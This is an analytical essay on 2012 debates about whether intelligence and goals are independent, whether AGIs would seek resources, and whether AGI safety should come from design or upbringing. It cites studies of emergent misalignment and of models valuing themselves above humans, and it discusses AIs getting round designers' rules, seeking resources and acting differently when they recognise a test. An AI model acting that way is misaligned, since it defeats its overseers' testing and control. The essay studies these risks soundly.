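Goertzel accepted the first part of the thesis but not the inference. In his second exchange with Muehlhauser, he argued that the inference would hold only if something like natural selection shaped the agents, and not if people engineered them carefully. He had made a similar objection to Omohundro's argument, which he thought worked for a population of separate AIs competing for resources. Muehlhauser also doubted that such a population would exist, but said the argument had never depended on one.

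Muehlhauser's reason was that intelligent systems work out which actions will probably achieve their final goals, rather than just following fixed rules about what to do in each situation. A good planner will notice if more computers would help. He added that if designers gave a superhuman AGI rules against such behaviour, it would realize that it could achieve more by getting round them.

He was right that planning can lead a machine to seek resources without any competition. The machine that went after a second computer to calculate more digits of pi had no rivals and no evolutionary history. But getting a useful resource isn't always the best plan. Suppose a robot has a 95 per cent chance of delivering a document by noon. A faster processor would raise this to 97 per cent if someone handed it over, but fetching one would take so long that the chance would fall to 90 per cent. A good planner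 would not fetch the processor, even though having it would help. Bostrom similarly wrote that agents without easy ways to acquire and use resources may not find more of them worth the effort.

Muehlhauser's point about rules also depends on whether the designers make them part of the machine's final goal. A rule against theft is an obstacle to a machine whose only final goal is to deliver documents. If the final goal is to deliver them without stealing, a plan that involves theft doesn't achieve it. Designers may fail to define stealing properly, but the machine has no reason to look for a way around a rule that is part of its goal.

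Goertzel's second reply was about the phrase "wide range". He said he might accept the inference if Bostrom had claimed that these means serve nearly all feasible goals in nearly all feasible situations, but then he would reject the claim itself. If 900 of 1,000 possible final goals made it worthwhile to acquire vast resources, but engineers only ever built machines with the other 100, Bostrom's first claim would be true and no machine would act on it. This is again the difference between which goals are possible and which are likely. It is a good objection to predicting what AGIs in general will do, but it gives little reassurance about a planner with a large, open-ended goal and easy ways to gain resources. Muehlhauser didn't answer the objection and referred readers to Bostrom's paper.

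Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, makes a more recent argument against convergence, based on the limits of computing. He argues that a machine with a single utility function could never examine enough possibilities to pursue power in general. Even a 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10^2000 possible versions. A machine trying to eliminate every obstacle to making paperclips would have to consider an endless list of threats, such as termites, rust, floods and software bugs. Heylighen thinks that language models avoid this problem by considering only next steps that are plausible given what they have learned from human writing, and that this filter contains human values.

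This is a strong argument against a machine that tries to calculate everything, but a machine doesn't need a complete list of obstacles to work out that another computer would be useful. If learned shortcuts let it write a good answer without comparing 10^2000 possible answers, similar shortcuts could let it make a good plan. Filtering for plausible steps would probably exclude Heylighen's example of feeding people into a paperclip factory, but it is less likely to exclude gathering money, computers and influence, because human writing often describes people doing that.

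### Goertzel's case after 2012

Goertzel (2015) returned to both theses in a review of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, where he compared the orthogonality thesis to a fact about thermodynamics. In principle, your head could spontaneously rearrange itself into a robotic three-headed chicken that loves the writings of Chairman Mao, but nobody worries about it. Physicists can explain why the chicken is so improbable, but Goertzel had no comparable theory of which goals are improbable, so his comparison assumes what he needed to prove. He complained in the same review that nobody knew enough to say whether Bostrom's "wide range" of agents meant 90 per cent of them or 0.01 per cent. That ignorance is equally a reason not to be confident that dangerous goals will be rare.

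He made a better point about "level of intelligence", which was that there may be no single scale for ranking minds, and some kinds of intelligence may suit some goals much better than others. For example, a mind that is excellent at proving theorems might be very bad at comforting a child. This makes the orthogonality thesis harder to state precisely, but it doesn't imply that a mind suited to acquiring power would have kind goals.

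In 2012 Goertzel had also thought that competition between AIs could produce drives such as self-preservation. He later argued that competition might work against them, because a system willing to create any successor has more freedom to design a winner than one that will only create successors sharing its identity and utility function. This is a real difficulty for anyone who derives self-preservation from competition. It isn't very reassuring, though, because the winners he described would care mainly about creating the most powerful successors.

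The essay also shows that his optimism rested only partly on intelligent machines having good values. He agreed that an AGI that starts with human-friendly goals and modifies itself freely will probably stop pursuing those goals. He partly agreed that a self-modifying superintelligence would most likely end up with goals with little in common with human values. He was much more doubtful that this would lead to human extinction, and suggested that such beings might go somewhere we can't detect and leave us alone.

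By 2025 Goertzel was making a bolder claim. He conceded that an arbitrarily intelligent mind could in theory have an arbitrarily stupid value system, but wrote that in practice certain kinds of minds naturally develop certain kinds of values. Mammals are more intelligent than reptiles and earthworms, and tend to show more compassion. Humans care about a wider range of creatures than most other mammals do, and he attributed this to our greater ability to empathize with beings unlike ourselves.

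Unlike in the interdependency thesis of 2012, greater intelligence is supposed to bring better values. But the animals are weak evidence for this claim. Mammals feed their young, and many live in groups, which could favour both warmth and larger brains without either causing the other. Heylighen traces the values of living things to natural selection, and a machine that became intelligent in some other way would not automatically acquire them. Differences among people also fit the claim badly. Armstrong noted that eminent scientists have ranged from the humanitarian Darwin to Shirō Ishii, who experimented on prisoners for the Japanese army. A few examples can't rule out a weak correlation between intelligence and kindness, but a weak correlation would be little protection against a superintelligence.

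### What language models show

Goertzel's other example was large language models, where he saw a limited link between intelligence and values. He added that people can influence the models' behaviour through training, which he took as a hint that machines can learn values.

A capable model with good values may well be a hint that intelligence leads to good values, but it is poor evidence against Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. If training gives a model its values, those values show what its designers chose, or at least what they put in. Different training might have produced an equally capable model with different values, as one would expect if the thesis is true.

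Heylighen's version of the argument relies less on the designers' choices. He claims that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to language models because they absorb human values along with human knowledge. A model that completes the sentence "Killing innocent people is" will choose words such as "morally wrong", because people usually write that. This could explain why a model's values are fairly human by default, and it casts doubt on Bostrom's guess that simple, alien goals are easier to build. Bostrom did allow for something similar when he wrote that a digital mind copied from a human brain might inherit human motives, though later changes could corrupt them.

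Experiments suggest that such corruption can be easy. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that a little additional training on risky financial data raised the language model Llama-3.3-70B's rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 per cent and lowered its average alignment score from 98.7 to 45.2. When the researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make it more honest, the rate fell to between 20 and 25 per cent, depending on the method. The change in behaviour after retraining supports orthogonality to the extent that the model remained as capable as before. It also contradicts Heylighen's suggestion that a language model's training on human writing makes harmful answers practically impossible.

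The same kind of experiment gives Goertzel some support, because training on one narrow subject led to bad behaviour on others. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) describe the effect as broad but uneven, and found that a model's internal activity before the narrow training could help predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. So a designer can't simply replace one goal and leave everything else in the model unchanged. Values and knowledge do seem to be interdependent in these systems, as Goertzel thought, but here the connection spread bad behaviour.

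The best evidence for a link between values and intelligence comes from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025). The study asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes drawn from a set of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. Larger models had more consistent preferences. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled groups of three outcomes formed a loop like that of Omohundro's driver. The preferences of more capable models were also more alike, roughly as the interdependency thesis predicts.

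However, this resemblance could come from similar training data and methods, in which case it wouldn't tell us much about a superintelligence built differently. Mazeika and colleagues also found cases in which models valued themselves above humans, despite their developers' efforts to control what they said. This counts against Goertzel's claim that intelligence brings better values, but it also complicates the reply that a model's values are the ones its designers chose. The researchers could deliberately change some of these preferences. When they trained a model to match the views of a citizens' assembly, its political bias decreased, including in situations the training had not covered. These were answers to hypothetical questions, so they are weaker evidence of what a model would do if it could bring about the outcomes.

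## Whether safety comes from design or from upbringing

If high intelligence doesn't reliably produce good goals, somebody has to supply them. The Institute wanted to work out the right goals before anyone built an AGI. Wang expected people to teach an AGI how to behave while it was young. Goertzel wanted to teach it too, but also to have programmers write some of its goals.

### What to do first

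Muehlhauser and Helm illustrated the Institute's view with a story about a genie. The genie says it will return in fifty years to enforce, throughout the universe, whatever consistent moral principles you give it. It will take them literally and accept no corrections. If you tell it to maximize pleasure, it may fill the universe with tiny minds repeating one blissful moment forever. If you tell it to minimize human suffering, it may painlessly kill everyone. An AGI that optimizes powerfully for a fixed goal would pose the same problem, so its makers would have to find every serious mistake in the goal before switching it on.

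Wang had in mind a machine whose goals change with its experience. In his dialogue with Muehlhauser, he called an AGI's intelligence "morally neutral". Its designers can give it any initial goals, but two copies with the same design and initial goals can later derive very different ones if their experiences differ. People would therefore control its morality mainly by controlling its experience, especially in its early years. Wang doubted that anyone could prove a theory of such education in advance. He expected people to learn most of it by working with "baby AGIs", so they would have to know how to build an AGI before they could know how to make one safe.

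Goertzel proposed studying early AGI systems, including artificial toddlers, scientists' helpers, video game characters and robot butlers, before humanity chose its next step. Researchers would use the results to develop a theory of AGI and its ethics. Humanity might then pause, build a superhuman AI, or create an "AGI Nanny" to watch over the human race and stop dangerous technologies from going wrong.

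Like the Institute, Goertzel defined intelligence by goals, so the definition alone didn't determine the order of research. The order he favored also depended on his forecast that a hard takeoff was very unlikely at the toddler stage.

### Whether anyone can guarantee safety

Goertzel doubted that a provably safe AGI was feasible. He argued that a proof applies to a mathematical model of a computer, while a real computer obeys physical laws that scientists keep revising. He added that no proof can rule out aliens who are waiting to intervene once our IQ reaches 333. These points rule out an absolute guarantee, but they apply equally to bridges, and engineers still calculate whether a bridge will stand, given what they know about steel. Goertzel acknowledged that "provably" might mean something like this kind of calculation.

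Goertzel also suspected that any highly intelligent system with a realistic amount of computing power would be fundamentally unpredictable. That needn't rule out a useful proof. A programmer can be surprised by a chess program's moves and still prove that it will never make an illegal one, because the rules of chess define an illegal move exactly. Nobody has a comparable definition of harming people. This was Goertzel's most serious objection, since proving that a machine will achieve some goal doesn't help if the goal is wrong. Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, added that the proof might require a formal description of the machine's surroundings. Rather than seek a proof, they aimed to make a friendly AGI significantly more likely than an unfriendly one.

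Wang's objections would remain even if somebody solved the problem of definition. When a system derives goals with too little knowledge and time, they need not follow logically from the ones its designers gave it. He also asked who would write the specification, since people rarely agree. And even a system with good goals could do harm through ignorance. A robot whose only goal is to keep a family healthy might mix bleach with an acidic cleaner to kill more germs, not knowing that the mixture gives off chlorine gas. A proof about its goals would not prevent this. Wang pointed out that a machine's safety in the world is an empirical matter, so people can have strong evidence for it but cannot prove it as they would a theorem.

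Muehlhauser agreed that knowing a machine's goals isn't enough to predict exactly what it will do, but he replied that the more knowledge and resources it has, the more confident we can be that it will achieve them. If a superintelligence's only final goal is to finish Super Mario Bros within 30 minutes, it will almost certainly succeed. On this view, greater ability makes accidents like the one with the bleach rarer and a badly chosen goal more dangerous. That is a good reason to worry more about goals as machines improve, although a very capable machine would also create situations that neither people nor the machine had met before.

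Muehlhauser did not claim to have a guarantee either. He told Wang that Friendly AI might be incoherent and looked impossible at the time. He still wanted people to work on it because it might be the only way to secure a good future, and because hard problems often look impossible until somebody has a few key insights.

### Learning what people want

When Wang said that a friendly AI would be mainly the result of education, Muehlhauser answered that he couldn't tell whether they disagreed. The approach Muehlhauser found most promising also has the machine learn human values. Yudkowsky proposed it in 2004 as "coherent extrapolated volition", which is roughly what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. In one of Muehlhauser and Helm's examples, Mary wants cake but wishes she didn't. A machine that served her present desires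 would bring the cake, while one that extrapolated her values might help her stop wanting it.

The machine would first need evidence about what people value, but their choices are often inconsistent. Suppose a man buys crisps on seven evenings out of ten and fruit on three. One existing method treats inconsistent choices as random departures from a person's true preferences, so it would probably conclude that he prefers crisps. Muehlhauser and Helm suggested using neuroscience to separate habit from deliberate choice. If he bought the crisps out of habit and chose fruit whenever he stopped to think, the machine might conclude that he prefers fruit.

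Yet in the same paper, Muehlhauser and Helm rejected proposals for machines to learn ethics from examples. They retold a story about an army that trained a neural network to spot tanks hidden in a forest. The network did well until the researchers tested it on new photographs. The pictures with tanks had all been taken on a sunny day and those without on a cloudy one, so the network had learned to recognise shadows. The story may be a legend, but machines do make this kind of mistake. They concluded that a goal system must be "explicit to be safe".

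The two positions are compatible if learning changes only the machine's beliefs. The machine would have the explicit goal of doing what people would want on reflection, and would learn from experience what that is. But in the kind of upbringing Wang described, experience changes the goals themselves.

A machine that acquires its values through upbringing might become cruel if it grew up with a family that is cruel to its dog. In the same family, a machine designed to extrapolate values would treat the cruelty as evidence about the family, and would consider whether they would approve of it on reflection. But if its designers had defined "on reflection" badly, it would have no reason to adopt a better definition, whereas a teacher might still be able to change the first machine's values. The design protects the machine from bad teachers but makes it depend more on its designers. It also doesn't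 solve the problem with the tanks, because the machine could still draw the wrong conclusion about what people want.

Goertzel called Yudkowsky's proposal infeasible, and with Pitt he offered an alternative in which people do most of the extrapolating. They would explore possible futures with others who disagree with them, as negotiators did in South Africa at the end of apartheid, until everyone accepted that the result kept enough of the essence of their own view. An AGI could then take its top goals from this "coherent blended volition". Goertzel and Pitt saw no strong reason to believe that everybody's extrapolated wishes would converge, and Muehlhauser and Helm also listed convergence as an open question. Blending can fail too, since people who refuse to compromise can prevent agreement, but the participants would know that it had failed, whereas a machine might extrapolate values to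 a conclusion that nobody could check.

### How far an AGI resembles a child

In his dialogue with Muehlhauser, Wang compared demanding a safe design for AI with requiring parents to have only babies who will never become criminals. One reader objected that children "routinely grow up to be awful people", and that an AGI would lack the drives and physical limits that make most human behaviour fairly predictable. Another replied that children on average grow up to be average people, not Genghis Khan, and that we don't usually fear very intelligent people. But we have only seen intelligent people with human powers, and a third reader asked how dangerous an average person would be with superhuman powers.

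Goertzel and Pitt also thought it risky to give human-like motives to a machine much more powerful than humans, because people with great power and no oversight often abuse it. They recommended giving the system a few stable top goals from which it would derive others, and wanted these goals to govern a significant share of its activity, though not all of it. Unlike Wang, Goertzel relied partly on designing a goal system better than a child's.

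A child also starts with much that a machine lacks. In *How to be a good parent to artificial intelligence*, Goertzel says that he passed on his values to his four children mostly by spending time with them in various situations, since preaching didn't work. This works partly because children are already equipped to learn values that way. *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals* considers a child who learns not to steal cookies, and makes the point that humans have many built-in tendencies related to stealing and getting caught. Goertzel and Pitt traced human empathy partly to parents' touch in infancy, and noted that a robot or video game character has no such history.

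Goertzel and Pitt wanted designers to build in the capacity for ethical learning. OpenCog would use its memory of events to compare a new dilemma with earlier ones, its memory of skills to form good habits, and its explicit knowledge to reason about principles. Another component would respond to other people's emotions. Teachers would start with practical matters such as sharing and introduce abstract ideas of justice later. Goertzel and Pitt planned to let human players teach OpenCog's characters inside a game, but the teaching programme was still a proposal when they wrote. At that time, the characters' goals included keeping up their energy and seeking company, and nobody had chosen these goals specifically to make the characters friendly.

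One reader defended the child analogy by arguing that people could control an AGI's upbringing far more closely than a child's. They could raise it in a virtual world, monitor its thoughts and copy the versions that turned out well. Parents have none of these advantages, but monitoring helps only if the people watching understand what they see. Another reader imagined monkeys keeping a man captive in a cave. The monkeys threaten him whenever he approaches the entrance but see no danger when he sits quietly at the back, building a machine gun from spare parts.

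Testing has limits too. If a system does something harmful in 3 of every 1,000 decisions, it has about a 5 per cent chance of getting through 1,000 independent trials without a single harmful one (0.997^1000 ≈ 0.05). After its release it would do about 3,000 harmful things in a million decisions. More trials would reduce this risk, but only if the virtual world resembled the real one and the system didn't behave differently when it recognised a test. Wang thought that controlling a system's experience was probably the main route to safety, but that complete control was practically impossible.

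### Whether to slow down

Wang's doubts about guarantees support only part of his case against the Institute's recommendation to speed up safety research and slow down work on AGI's abilities. The reader who complained about awful children noticed this. If nobody can design a safe AGI, that may be a reason not to fund research into safe designs, but it is not a reason to build an unsafe one sooner.

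Muehlhauser challenged Wang's claim that higher safety requires more research on "all related topics" by asking about making the H5N1 bird flu virus deadlier, a reference to the virologist Ron Fouchier's alteration of it. He said he was trying to understand Wang's principle, not broadly comparing AGI research to work on superviruses. The example does show that the principle isn't true of every subject. Wang could have answered that virologists already know a good deal about viruses and can study vaccines without creating a deadlier virus, whereas nobody yet knew what an AGI would be like.

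Muehlhauser disputed that last step as well. He gave Wang a list of open problems and said that most don't require knowing how to build an AGI. His outline *So you want to save the world* covered ways to confine an AI, designs that could accept safe goals, the choice of those goals, and broader strategy. His example in the dialogue was finding out what humans want, which philosophers and AI researchers could study straight away. This answers Wang's claim that there was "no chance" of knowing how to make an AGI safe without knowing how to build one. It is less convincing for confinement, which depends more on what the machine can do. Wang was also in a poor position to judge the Institute's technical programme. *Proposal for “Open Problems in Friendly AI”* admits that the Institute had not yet explained much of it, and recommends keeping much of it secret.

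Goertzel and Pitt argued for developing AGI sooner. Computers and programming tools keep improving, so a project that starts later will move faster and leave less time to study each stage. Suppose a project that starts in 2012 takes 20 years and produces AGI in 2032, while one that starts in 2022 takes 12 years and produces it in 2034. Starting early allows up to 20 years of research on young systems instead of 12, but AGI arrives two years sooner. People should start early if they can learn about safety only from young systems, as Wang thought, but waiting looks better if they can make good progress without them, as Muehlhauser thought.

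Goertzel and Pitt also thought a ban would fail because nobody can draw a clear legal line between AGI and useful narrow AI, countries that ignored the ban would gain an advantage, and secret software is harder to detect than a nuclear test. These are serious practical objections, but they undermine Goertzel's own plan, in which humanity studies toddler-level AGIs and then decides whether to pause. If no government can enforce a ban even after a breakthrough has made AGI look close, a pause may not be possible when the evidence supports one.

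In his last message to Muehlhauser, Goertzel observed that in democratic societies a rough intuition is often enough to start a project, while stopping someone else's takes an ironclad argument or a lot of hysteria. That description seems fair, but it doesn't follow that builders should need less evidence than their critics when a mistake could harm everyone.

### How developers make today's models

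The developers of today's leading language models train them rather than writing down a utility function. They adjust an enormous set of numbers until the model predicts text well, then train it further by rewarding the kinds of answers they want. People may judge those answers, or another model may score them against written guidelines. Developers use the guidelines as teaching material, though they look like explicit goals, and the model may learn something different from what is written in them.

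Training a language model is closer to upbringing than to the Institute's plan of 2012, though Wang's comparison fits only loosely. A baby AGI would learn by acting in the world and would keep changing its goals throughout its life. A language model learns mostly from text written by millions of strangers, and its internal settings usually stay fixed while people use it. But developers can test and retrain it before they release it, much as the reader who defended the child analogy had hoped.

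In his 2025 essay, Goertzel took the effects of such training as a hint that machines can learn values. But training can influence a model without giving its trainers control over what it learns. After the model was trained on risky financial data, its answers to other questions became misaligned. The network in the tank story similarly learned something other than what its trainers intended.

Goertzel also accused Yudkowsky and Soares of treating beneficial AGI as impossible. A reader who commented on his essay objected that their book's warning is about a superintelligence built with anything like current technology. The reader argued that people grow neural networks instead of crafting them, so developers understand the training process without knowing what goals it has produced. Muehlhauser and Helm's demand for an explicit goal system would rule out such models for the same reason.

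Goertzel criticises systems built to pursue narrow rewards, such as predicting the next token. He puts his hopes instead in Hyperon's design, with work in education, healthcare and science to shape its values afterwards. He still speaks of raising "mind children", but the upbringing he recommends now depends heavily on the system having the right design.

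## Which disagreements were about words

On 19 April 2012, three months into their argument, Muehlhauser suggested to Goertzel that the word "intelligence" might be hindering their discussion. If he was right, some of their disputes would disappear once they stopped using it.

In October 2011, the *Philosophical Review* published *Verbal Disputes*, in which the philosopher David Chalmers described a way to check whether a disagreement is about words. Goertzel and Muehlhauser already admired his earlier paper on the Singularity. Goertzel told Muehlhauser that the Institute should defend the Scary Idea with an argument of that quality, and Muehlhauser wished that Bostrom and Yudkowsky had written such a paper ten years before.

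### Banning the word

Chalmers begins with a story from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel moves around the trunk, always keeping the trunk between them. Whether the man goes round the squirrel depends on what "going round" means. He does if it means passing to the north, east, south and west of the squirrel, but not if it means being in front of it, then beside it, then behind it. Everybody agrees about where the man and the squirrel were at each moment, so they have nothing left to argue about once they distinguish the two meanings.

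A dispute is verbal, for Chalmers, when it arises wholly from a disagreement about what some word means. He recommends this test:

1. Ban the word.
2. Look for a sentence without it that the parties still disagree about, where settling that disagreement would settle at least part of the original one.
3. If there is such a sentence, the dispute was not wholly verbal. If there isn't, it probably was.

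Banning the word "planet" from an argument about whether Pluto is one seems to leave little to dispute, but people can still disagree about whether a suspect used the knife without calling him a "murderer".

Many disputes are partly verbal, and how we classify a dispute depends on who is arguing. Two people may disagree over a sentence only because they use a word differently, while another two use the same sentence to disagree about the world. The test of banning the disputed word can also fail when that word is very basic. If "good" were a language's only moral word, two people who banned it might be unable to say what they disagreed about, even though their disagreement was real.

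Cohnitz (2020), in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*, notes that if a dispute is merely verbal, the right response is to declare it over. According to *(Mere) Verbalness and Substantivity Revisited*, anyone who calls a philosophical debate merely verbal has a heavy burden of proof, because philosophers usually express themselves carefully. Muehlhauser's correspondents were busy engineers answering email, so confusion over words was more likely, but one still has to identify it case by case.

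### Muehlhauser's substitutes for "intelligence"

Muehlhauser was already using much the same method, which he called replacing the symbol with the substance. In January, Goertzel complained that Muehlhauser was in effect requiring him to accept one opinion about the ultimate meaning of intelligence. Muehlhauser replied that Goertzel had misunderstood him. His definition was "merely a stipulated definition", and he would happily use another as long as both knew which one they were using. He said they could also drop the word "intelligence" and talk about "efficient cross-domain optimization" or "achieving complex goals in complex environments" instead.

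Muehlhauser made Wang a similar offer on 10 April. He did not want to encourage a merely verbal dispute, so he said Wang could call the ability in question "instrumental rationality" or the "ability to achieve one's goals". Nine days later he proposed the term "optimization power" to Goertzel, meaning roughly how well an agent can shape the world to suit its preferences, whatever those are.

This last substitute was less neutral than the others. It removes the word "intelligence" but assumes that the agent has a preference ordering and that we can usefully describe its behaviour as moving the world up that ordering. Goertzel did not accept this, writing that he was not confident that what a superhuman AGI does "will be usefully describable as optimizing anything". He could say so without mentioning intelligence, so banning the word did not remove their disagreement, which was about what superhuman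 machines will be like. They may still have understood "usefully" differently, since a description that doesn't help explain a machine's inner life might still help predict whether it will take our electricity.

Chalmers discusses a reaction very like Goertzel's complaint about ultimate meanings. Two philosophers might distinguish two kinds of freedom, agree about everything else, including how valuable each is, and still insist that they disagree about which is *really* freedom. Chalmers can't see what would depend on the answer, unless they are interested in the word itself. He would rather ask what we want a concept for and then find out what can serve that purpose.

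That seems to count against Goertzel, who expected a future theory to vindicate his feeling that some goals are stupid. But Chalmers allows that work on a concept can be real progress. Mathematicians learned something by clarifying the idea of a limit, because they needed limits to explain continuous functions and derivatives. A theory that ranks some goals as stupider than others would similarly be useful if it predicted which goals a powerful machine would abandon. Goertzel's rough test, which depends on which goals freely developing systems end up with, was a step towards such a theory.

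Goertzel's phrase "out of harmony with the Cosmos" is harder to put in other words. He may have meant that a universe full of Mickey Mouse shapes would be bad, whoever wanted it. If so, he was using "stupid" much as other people use "bad", and avoiding the word wouldn't settle the dispute, because he and Muehlhauser would still disagree about whether a goal can be bad except by the standard of some other goal. Muehlhauser wrote that he didn't know what the phrase meant, and Goertzel said that explaining it would take them too far afield.

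### Whose notion of AGI was broader

Wang and Muehlhauser first disagreed about the meaning of "AGI". In his first reply to Muehlhauser, on 8 April, Wang objected that the Institute's advice rested on a speculative idea of what people would create. He wrote that most AGI researchers did not share the Institute's definition of intelligence and that nobody would ever build that kind of AGI.

The same day, Muehlhauser replied that his notion of intelligence was broader than Wang's, so they could adopt Wang's definition and reach the same conclusion. He restated the Institute's claim in Wang's terms, saying that a very broad range of agents with a roughly human-level capacity for adaptation, working with insufficient knowledge and resources, would pursue the same instrumental goals.

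"No you cannot," Wang replied. AIXI was not intelligent by his definition, so most of the Institute's conclusions, which were about systems of that type, would not apply to intelligent systems as he defined them. He added that broader notions are not always better in science, because one that covers too many different designs may support only trivial conclusions. He accepted calling both AIXI and NARS "AGI" because the two projects had similar aims, but he thought that almost everything Muehlhauser had written about AIXI was hardly relevant to NARS.

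For cases like this, Chalmers suggests giving each definition its own word. We can call the ability to use resources efficiently to reach goals "optimizing skill", and the ability to adapt with too little knowledge and time "adaptiveness". AIXI has no adaptiveness, because it never runs short of resources, and Muehlhauser could accept that. AIXI may not have optimizing skill either, since a machine that computes without limit is hardly efficient. Muehlhauser avoided this problem by referring to AIXI-like systems that someone had "implemented/approximated successfully". Such an approximation would be finite, and Wang had no reason to deny that it might be good at reaching goals. Whether AIXI itself is intelligent is therefore a question about how to use the word "intelligent".

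Whether one argument covers both AIXI and NARS is a question about the machines, because both must have the properties the argument relies on. Belonging to the same broad category isn't enough. For example, bicycles are vehicles, but the argument that vehicles pollute because they burn petrol doesn't apply to them. The argument that vehicles can injure pedestrians does apply, because it relies only on weight and speed.

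Muehlhauser's argument had parts of both sorts. His conclusion that a machine will acquire resources required the machine to make plans and to be in a situation where more resources were worth the effort of getting them. It did not require the machine to keep the same goals. Suppose a machine takes up a new main goal every month, and in nine months out of twelve it gets another computer to help with that month's goal. If it keeps them all, it will have nine more computers at the end of the year. His conclusion that a machine will protect its goals, however, required the machine to judge possible futures by a final goal, and NARS may not do that consistently.

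Wang replied that an adaptive system's goals change with its experience, so nobody can restrict its goals without restricting its experience. This counts against the claim about protecting goals much more than against the claim about acquiring resources. He could still have said that NARS would try to acquire a computer only if experience had taught it what computers are good for. Someone could investigate that by building and training such a system.

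Wang's statement that nobody will ever build the Institute's kind of AGI has at least three possible meanings. If he meant AIXI, he and Muehlhauser agreed, since Muehlhauser had told Goertzel in January that no machine would use Solomonoff induction itself. Muehlhauser took him to mean a machine that beats people at reaching goals in virtually every domain, but Wang never defended the claim that nobody would build one, and in 2019 he accepted that machines may well overtake people at solving problems. He may instead have meant a powerful machine whose goals stay fixed. This reading best fits the rest of what he wrote, and under it he and Muehlhauser did disagree about what people could build.

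Chalmers notes that two people can also seem to agree only because they understand a term differently. Wang and Muehlhauser would have been an example if Wang had accepted that AGI is likely this century without asking what Muehlhauser meant by "AGI".

### Sorting the disagreements

The table shows the results of the test for nine disagreements from the three exchanges. "Factual" here includes predictions and engineering questions that nobody could settle in 2012.

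| Disagreement | Kind | Reason | Passage from 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is AIXI intelligent? | Verbal | Neither man expected anyone to build it, and they differed only over what to call it | Muehlhauser and Wang, 10 April |
| Is the Mickey Mouse goal stupid? | Partly verbal, partly about values | Muehlhauser contrasted "stupid" with skill at reaching goals, while Goertzel applied it to the goal itself | Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 13 January to 10 March |
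| Will superhuman machines be optimizers? | Mostly factual | The disagreement survived the loss of the word "intelligence" | Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 19 and 20 April |
| Should limited minds approximate ideal probability theory? | Factual | Both accepted the mathematics and differed over whether it is a good guide for finite machines | Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 13 to 21 January |
| Will an AGI keep its final goals? | Factual | It depends on how learning affects a machine's goals | Muehlhauser and Wang, 12 and 19 April |
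| Are very capable machines likely to have bizarre goals? | Factual | Goertzel allowed that they might be possible in principle but doubted that they were likely | Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 12 April |
| Can people make AGI safe before they know how to build it? | Factual | It depends on which problems they can solve without a working system | Muehlhauser and Wang, 12 and 19 April |
| How much should a small risk of extinction count? | About values | People who accept the same risk can still weigh it differently against the benefits | Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 11 March |
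| Who has to prove their case, the builder or the critic? | Burden of proof | People can agree on the risk and still differ over who must produce the evidence | Muehlhauser and Goertzel, Goertzel's last message |

Several of these disagreements arose between people who used similar definitions. On 14 January Muehlhauser pointed out that his definition and Goertzel's both treat what an agent values as logically separate from its ability to get it. Goertzel had said nearly the same the day before, and had called this way of thinking very useful. But in April he doubted that intelligence and goals vary independently in practice. His working definition can't explain that doubt, because it was nearly the same as Muehlhauser's.

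Muehlhauser and Wang defined intelligence differently but agreed on some important points. Wang wrote that nobody yet knew enough about the safety of AGI to draw any sure conclusion, and Muehlhauser said he certainly agreed. Wang also wrote that banning research because of imaginary risks harms humanity no less than risky research does. Muehlhauser answered "Yes, of course," but argued that the risks of AGI were not imaginary.

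The disagreement in the last row of the table is about the burden of proof, though it is easy to mistake for one about facts. Suppose two people both think a project has a 10 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. One thinks critics may stop a project only if they can show that catastrophe is more likely than not, so she lets it continue. The other thinks builders may proceed only if they can show that the chance is below 1 per cent, so he wants it stopped. They disagree even though they have the same forecast and can have the same definition of intelligence.

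Goertzel had a rule much like hers in mind when he compared starting a project with stopping somebody else's. He said his intuitions about OpenCog could interest other people enough for them to develop their own and help him build it, but the Institute's intuitions about danger would not get his work stopped. Wang similarly told Muehlhauser that it was perfectly fine to promote his own research and try to attract people to it, but that nobody had the evidence to ask others to slow down.

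Goertzel acknowledged that Muehlhauser hadn't said he wanted to halt AGI development. Muehlhauser wanted humanity to slow one kind of research and speed up another, which could happen through persuasion and funding as well as bans. Asking people to change their priorities should require less proof than forcing them to stop, so Goertzel's contrast between trying and stopping leaves out most of what the Institute was doing.

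Some disagreements are hard to classify because one party never engaged with the other's argument. Wang could not access Bostrom's paper on instrumental goals and guessed that it made additional assumptions. Muehlhauser promised to email it to him, but Wang's next message, two days later, restated his own position without discussing the paper. Not having it probably mattered less than it seems, because Wang cited it in an article later that year and still thought that an AGI's goals would change. He also had no time to review Muehlhauser and Helm's paper in detail, and instead explained why he rejected its main suggestion.

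In a comment under the dialogue, Muehlhauser said he wished Wang had read the articles linked in his messages, which were meant to explain why Wang's position was misguided. A reader replied that nobody should expect a correspondent to read five links in an email unless he already takes the sender very seriously. The reader thought it would have been better to name a couple of essential articles at the start, as Wang had done with his own papers.

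### What readers made of it

Some readers of the dialogues on LessWrong thought language helped explain the impasse. One remarked that much of the conversation with Wang, like the earlier one with Goertzel, was about definitions. Another thought that some of Wang's claims seemed wrong only because he didn't use the community's terminology, and asked for a charitable translation.

One of Wang's critics asked him to stop saying "adaptive" and explain exactly why an AI can't have fixed goals. This was good advice, because the word blurred the difference between two claims. Wang had written that an AGI will necessarily be adaptive, and that its active goals will therefore keep changing. Muehlhauser accepted the first claim, that a capable machine must learn from experience, but denied the second, that what it learns will weaken the influence of its original goals. Wang had reasons for the second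 claim in his theory of how goals arise, but in the dialogue he mostly pointed to his book.

He also told Muehlhauser that fixing a system's goals, knowledge and resources might guarantee its safety, but that the system would then be no more intelligent than an ordinary computer. Without the word "intelligent," the question is how much a machine can do if nothing about it changes. Today's language models, which change little while people use them, suggest that it could do a lot, but they also show that fixed settings don't guarantee safety.

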